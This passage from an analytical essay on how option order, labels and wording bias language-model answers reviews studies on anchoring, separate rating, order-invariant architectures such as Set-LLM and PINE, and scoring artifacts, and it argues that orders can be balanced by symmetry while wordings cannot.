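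| Even-handed | The design gives every option the same treatment | Not if it lists options in a fixed order |

In the first sense, the conclusion is true but unimportant. Every prompt has to contain words, but a feature of a prompt does not necessarily bias the model's answer.

No prompt that lists options is neutral for every possible model, because a program that always picks the first option will change its answer whenever a different option comes first. This can be shown without experiments on GPT-4, but it is not evidence of how often real models behave like that program.

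Whether a prompt is "inert here" depends on the evidence in each case. A prompt may also produce an unbiased answer without being inert, if two biases cancel. Suppose first place and the label B each add 0.8 to an applicant's log-odds. A prompt that lists Rivera first as C and Novak second as B gives each applicant one advantage, so the model's own preference decides. But in a model where B adds only 0.2, the same prompt favours Rivera by 0.6. A prompt tuned to be unbiased in one model can therefore be biased in another.

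Even-handedness is a property of the design, so a user can check it without running the model. A prompt that lists "B: Rivera, C: Novak" is not even-handed on its own, but pairing it with a second prompt that swaps the names makes the design even-handed. Drawing the order at random is even-handed in advance, because each applicant has the same chance of coming first, but after the draw one of them has the advantage.

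### Questions whose answers do not move

The most direct objection to the claim that no prompt can be neutral is that order and labels often change nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its exam answers about as often when asked the same question twice as when the options were reordered. For most of those questions, almost any order would have had no effect on the answer.

But a model's answer can be hard to sway even when it is wrong. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, gave six small models 50 factual questions with numerical answers, such as Gandhi's age at death. Some prompts began with an irrelevant sentence like "The slot machine stopped on 79." The researchers measured how much probability this sentence moved among nine possible answers. The more certain a model had been without the sentence, the less its probabilities moved.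 Once the researchers accounted for certainty, the model's accuracy made no detectable difference.

Owusu and Feldman tested irrelevant numbers rather than order or labels, but the biases in Huang's moral dilemmas were also largest near ties.

A user who sees one answer usually can't tell whether it depends on the form of the prompt. To find out, they have to run the prompt in other forms, and they can then average the answers.

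Small prompt changes also matter more when someone uses the answers as a set. In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) had three Llama 3.1 models classify the main contribution of 816 biomedical papers as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Rearranging the options or reversing the question altered roughly 5 to 25 percent of the labels, depending on the model and the change.

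Li then used the labels to estimate whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. With the smallest model's original labels, technical advances received about 6 percent fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After one reshuffling of the options, the difference was about 28 percent and statistically significant. After another, it was about 7 percent and again not significant. Most of the labels stayed the same each time, but a researcher who ran only one version could have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference.

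### Rating each option separately

If a list causes the problem, a user can ask about each option in a separate prompt, so that the options have no order and need no letters. Li's Independent Probability Assessment does this with three categories, asking, for example, whether a paper's main contribution is "Technical Advance". The model answers yes or no, and Li divides the probability of "yes" for each category by the total for all three.

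However, the new question ends by asking for "only Yes or No", and swapping the order of those two words had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to moral questions. Li did not test for a bias towards either word.

A bias of this kind does less damage when every option receives the same question. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one category with 30 percent probability and to another with 10 percent. Dividing each by their total gives shares of 75 and 25 percent. If a bias towards "yes" adds 2 to both log-odds, the probabilities become 76 and 45 percent, and the shares become 63 and 37 percent. The first category still has the larger share, but the model appears less confident in it.

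Dividing each probability by the total also hides whether the model accepts or rejects a description. For a paper on health-care priorities in Oregon, the smallest model's shares were 0.326, 0.337 and 0.337, which Li treats as equivalent to guessing. The model would get almost exactly these shares if it accepted all three descriptions of the paper, with probabilities of 97, 100 and 100 percent, or if it rejected all three, with probabilities of 9.7, 10 and 10 percent.

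Numerical ratings have similar scale effects. If a model rates applicants in whole numbers, two applicants it would otherwise rate 7.6 and 8.4 both get an 8 and tie. A scale is also an ordered list, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested showed an order bias when choosing a score from a scale. Li did not measure how much scale effects change the final choice, so this argument is an inference from other experiments and the arithmetic of rounding.

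Rating each option separately treats the options equally, but the form of the question can still affect the ratings. Separate ratings may also be less accurate, as they were for the research designs in Tampered ML. Free-text answers have a similar limit, because the user still has to word the request and, if it names the options, choose their order.

### Models built to ignore order

A different approach is to change the model. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) alters the two parts of a transformer that carry information about order.

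The first is the numbering of positions. An ordinary model numbers the tokens from the start of the prompt to the end, but Set-LLM starts every option at the same number. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, each option begins at position 6. The second is the causal mask, which Set-LLM replaces with one that blocks attention between the options but lets the text after them attend to all of them. Because the options share position numbers, a model without this block could not tell which description belonged to which city if a prompt called one city great and another awful.

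Egressy and Stühmer prove that the resulting model, Set-LLM, gives the same output for every order of the options. They tested it on school science questions from ARC, using Gemma 2B, a small Google model. After training on such questions, the ordinary version averaged 55.2 percent across the different orders but got only 23.7 percent of questions right in every order. Set-LLM scored 57.8 percent on both measures. A majority vote over all possible orders raised the ordinary model to 58.9 percent, but that takes 24 runs for a question with four options.

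*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same invariance without retraining. Its method, PINE, lets the options attend to each other in both directions and replaces the order in the prompt with one that the model computes. When the model processes an option, it puts that option last and arranges the others by how strongly the option attends to them, placing those with the most attention closest. PINE calculates this attention without using positions, so the order in which the user typed the options has no effect. When models judged pairs of reasoned answers, PINE improved their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

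These methods refute the second step of the argument for order, because the typed prompt still puts one option first but the order can't change the answer. They don't refute the conclusion, because the wording can still affect the answer. Someone also has to mark which parts of the prompt are interchangeable. Egressy and Stühmer had to remove the numbering from one set of questions because numbers imply an order.

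Removing one bias can introduce another. In an early version of PINE, Wang and colleagues summed the attention over each option's tokens instead of averaging it, and found that this replaced the position bias with a length bias.

People who use a commercial model through a website cannot use either method, because both require access to the model's internals. The evidence for Set-LLM also comes only from models with at most 8 billion parameters, which Egressy and Stühmer trained separately for each set of multiple-choice questions.

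### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is an artifact of how models are evaluated. Scoring software often looks for an answer in one exact format, or compares the probabilities of a few fixed strings such as "A" and "B". If a new wording leads the model to express the right answer differently, the software may mark it wrong.

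One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. With the usual scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, scoring software that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so using a language model is not the only way to get stable scores.

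This is strong evidence against some dramatic claims about benchmark scores. But accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73 percent of the questions overall, and for only 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. Because these changes went in both directions, they had little effect on the total. The check would also miss switches from one wrong answer to another.

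The objection does not apply to the main results on order and labels either. Brucks and Toubia's comparisons had no answer key, so their software could not have marked correct answers as wrong. Rigid scoring also can't explain why GPT-4 preferred B to C when each set had the two labels equally often.

### Orders form a complete set, but wordings do not

Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write their 12 templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. Another writer's paraphrases might have had a larger or smaller effect on the answers. Tests of option order don't have this problem, because four options have the same 24 possible orders no matter who lists them.

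Symmetry also determines how much weight each order should get. If the prompt that lists Rivera first has weight *w*, the prompt that lists Novak first has weight 1 − *w*. The two weights swap if the applicants exchange names. The weighting therefore treats the applicants alike only if *w* = 1 − *w*, so each order must get half. By the same reasoning, each of the *k*! orders of *k* options must get equal weight.

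Labels can be balanced in a similar way. Once the user has chosen a set of labels, each option should carry each one equally often. There is no fixed list to choose from, since anything from letters to invented words can serve as a label. The choice can still affect the strength of the order bias, as it did in GPT-4, but a balanced design doesn't give either applicant the better label more often.

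No such rule exists for wordings. Swapping Rivera and Novak does not turn "Which applicant is better?" into "Which of the two is the better applicant?", so treating the applicants alike is no reason to weight the two questions equally, or to include both.

A prompt has no definite number of wordings, because whoever lists them decides whether a near-copy counts as separate. Adding a near-copy moves the average answer across wordings towards the answer to the wording it copies.

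Opposite questions are a partial exception. Replacing "approve" with "oppose" swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no", which is a natural reason to weight the two questions equally. But there is no equally natural reason to choose that pair of verbs, and GPT-5.6 Luna's yes-no bias grew when Huang worded the two questions differently.

A researcher could instead weight each wording by how often people use it, so that the average reflects the answers users get. But doctors and patients may word the same question differently, so the average would depend on whose questions the researcher collected.

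The closest precedent for this contrast is a remark by Ivanković and Moles. They consider a randomized layout neutral in the sense that no designer is steering anyone towards an option, but find it hard to imagine how a doctor could randomize the framing of a diagnosis. They do not apply this to prompts, and neither they nor Brucks and Toubia derive the weights from symmetry, so the argument about order and wording is an inference rather than a finding of either paper.

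If it is right, the 32 prompts in Study 1 combine two different kinds of average. They include both orders of the candidate sets and both ways of assigning each pair of labels, so another researcher who balanced these features would have to include the same arrangements. But they include only two framings and two instructions about explaining the answer, all of which Brucks and Toubia chose. Another researcher could follow their advice just as carefully, choose different wordings and get a different average. Researchers who average over wordings therefore need to list them, whereas "averaged over both orders" is already a complete description.
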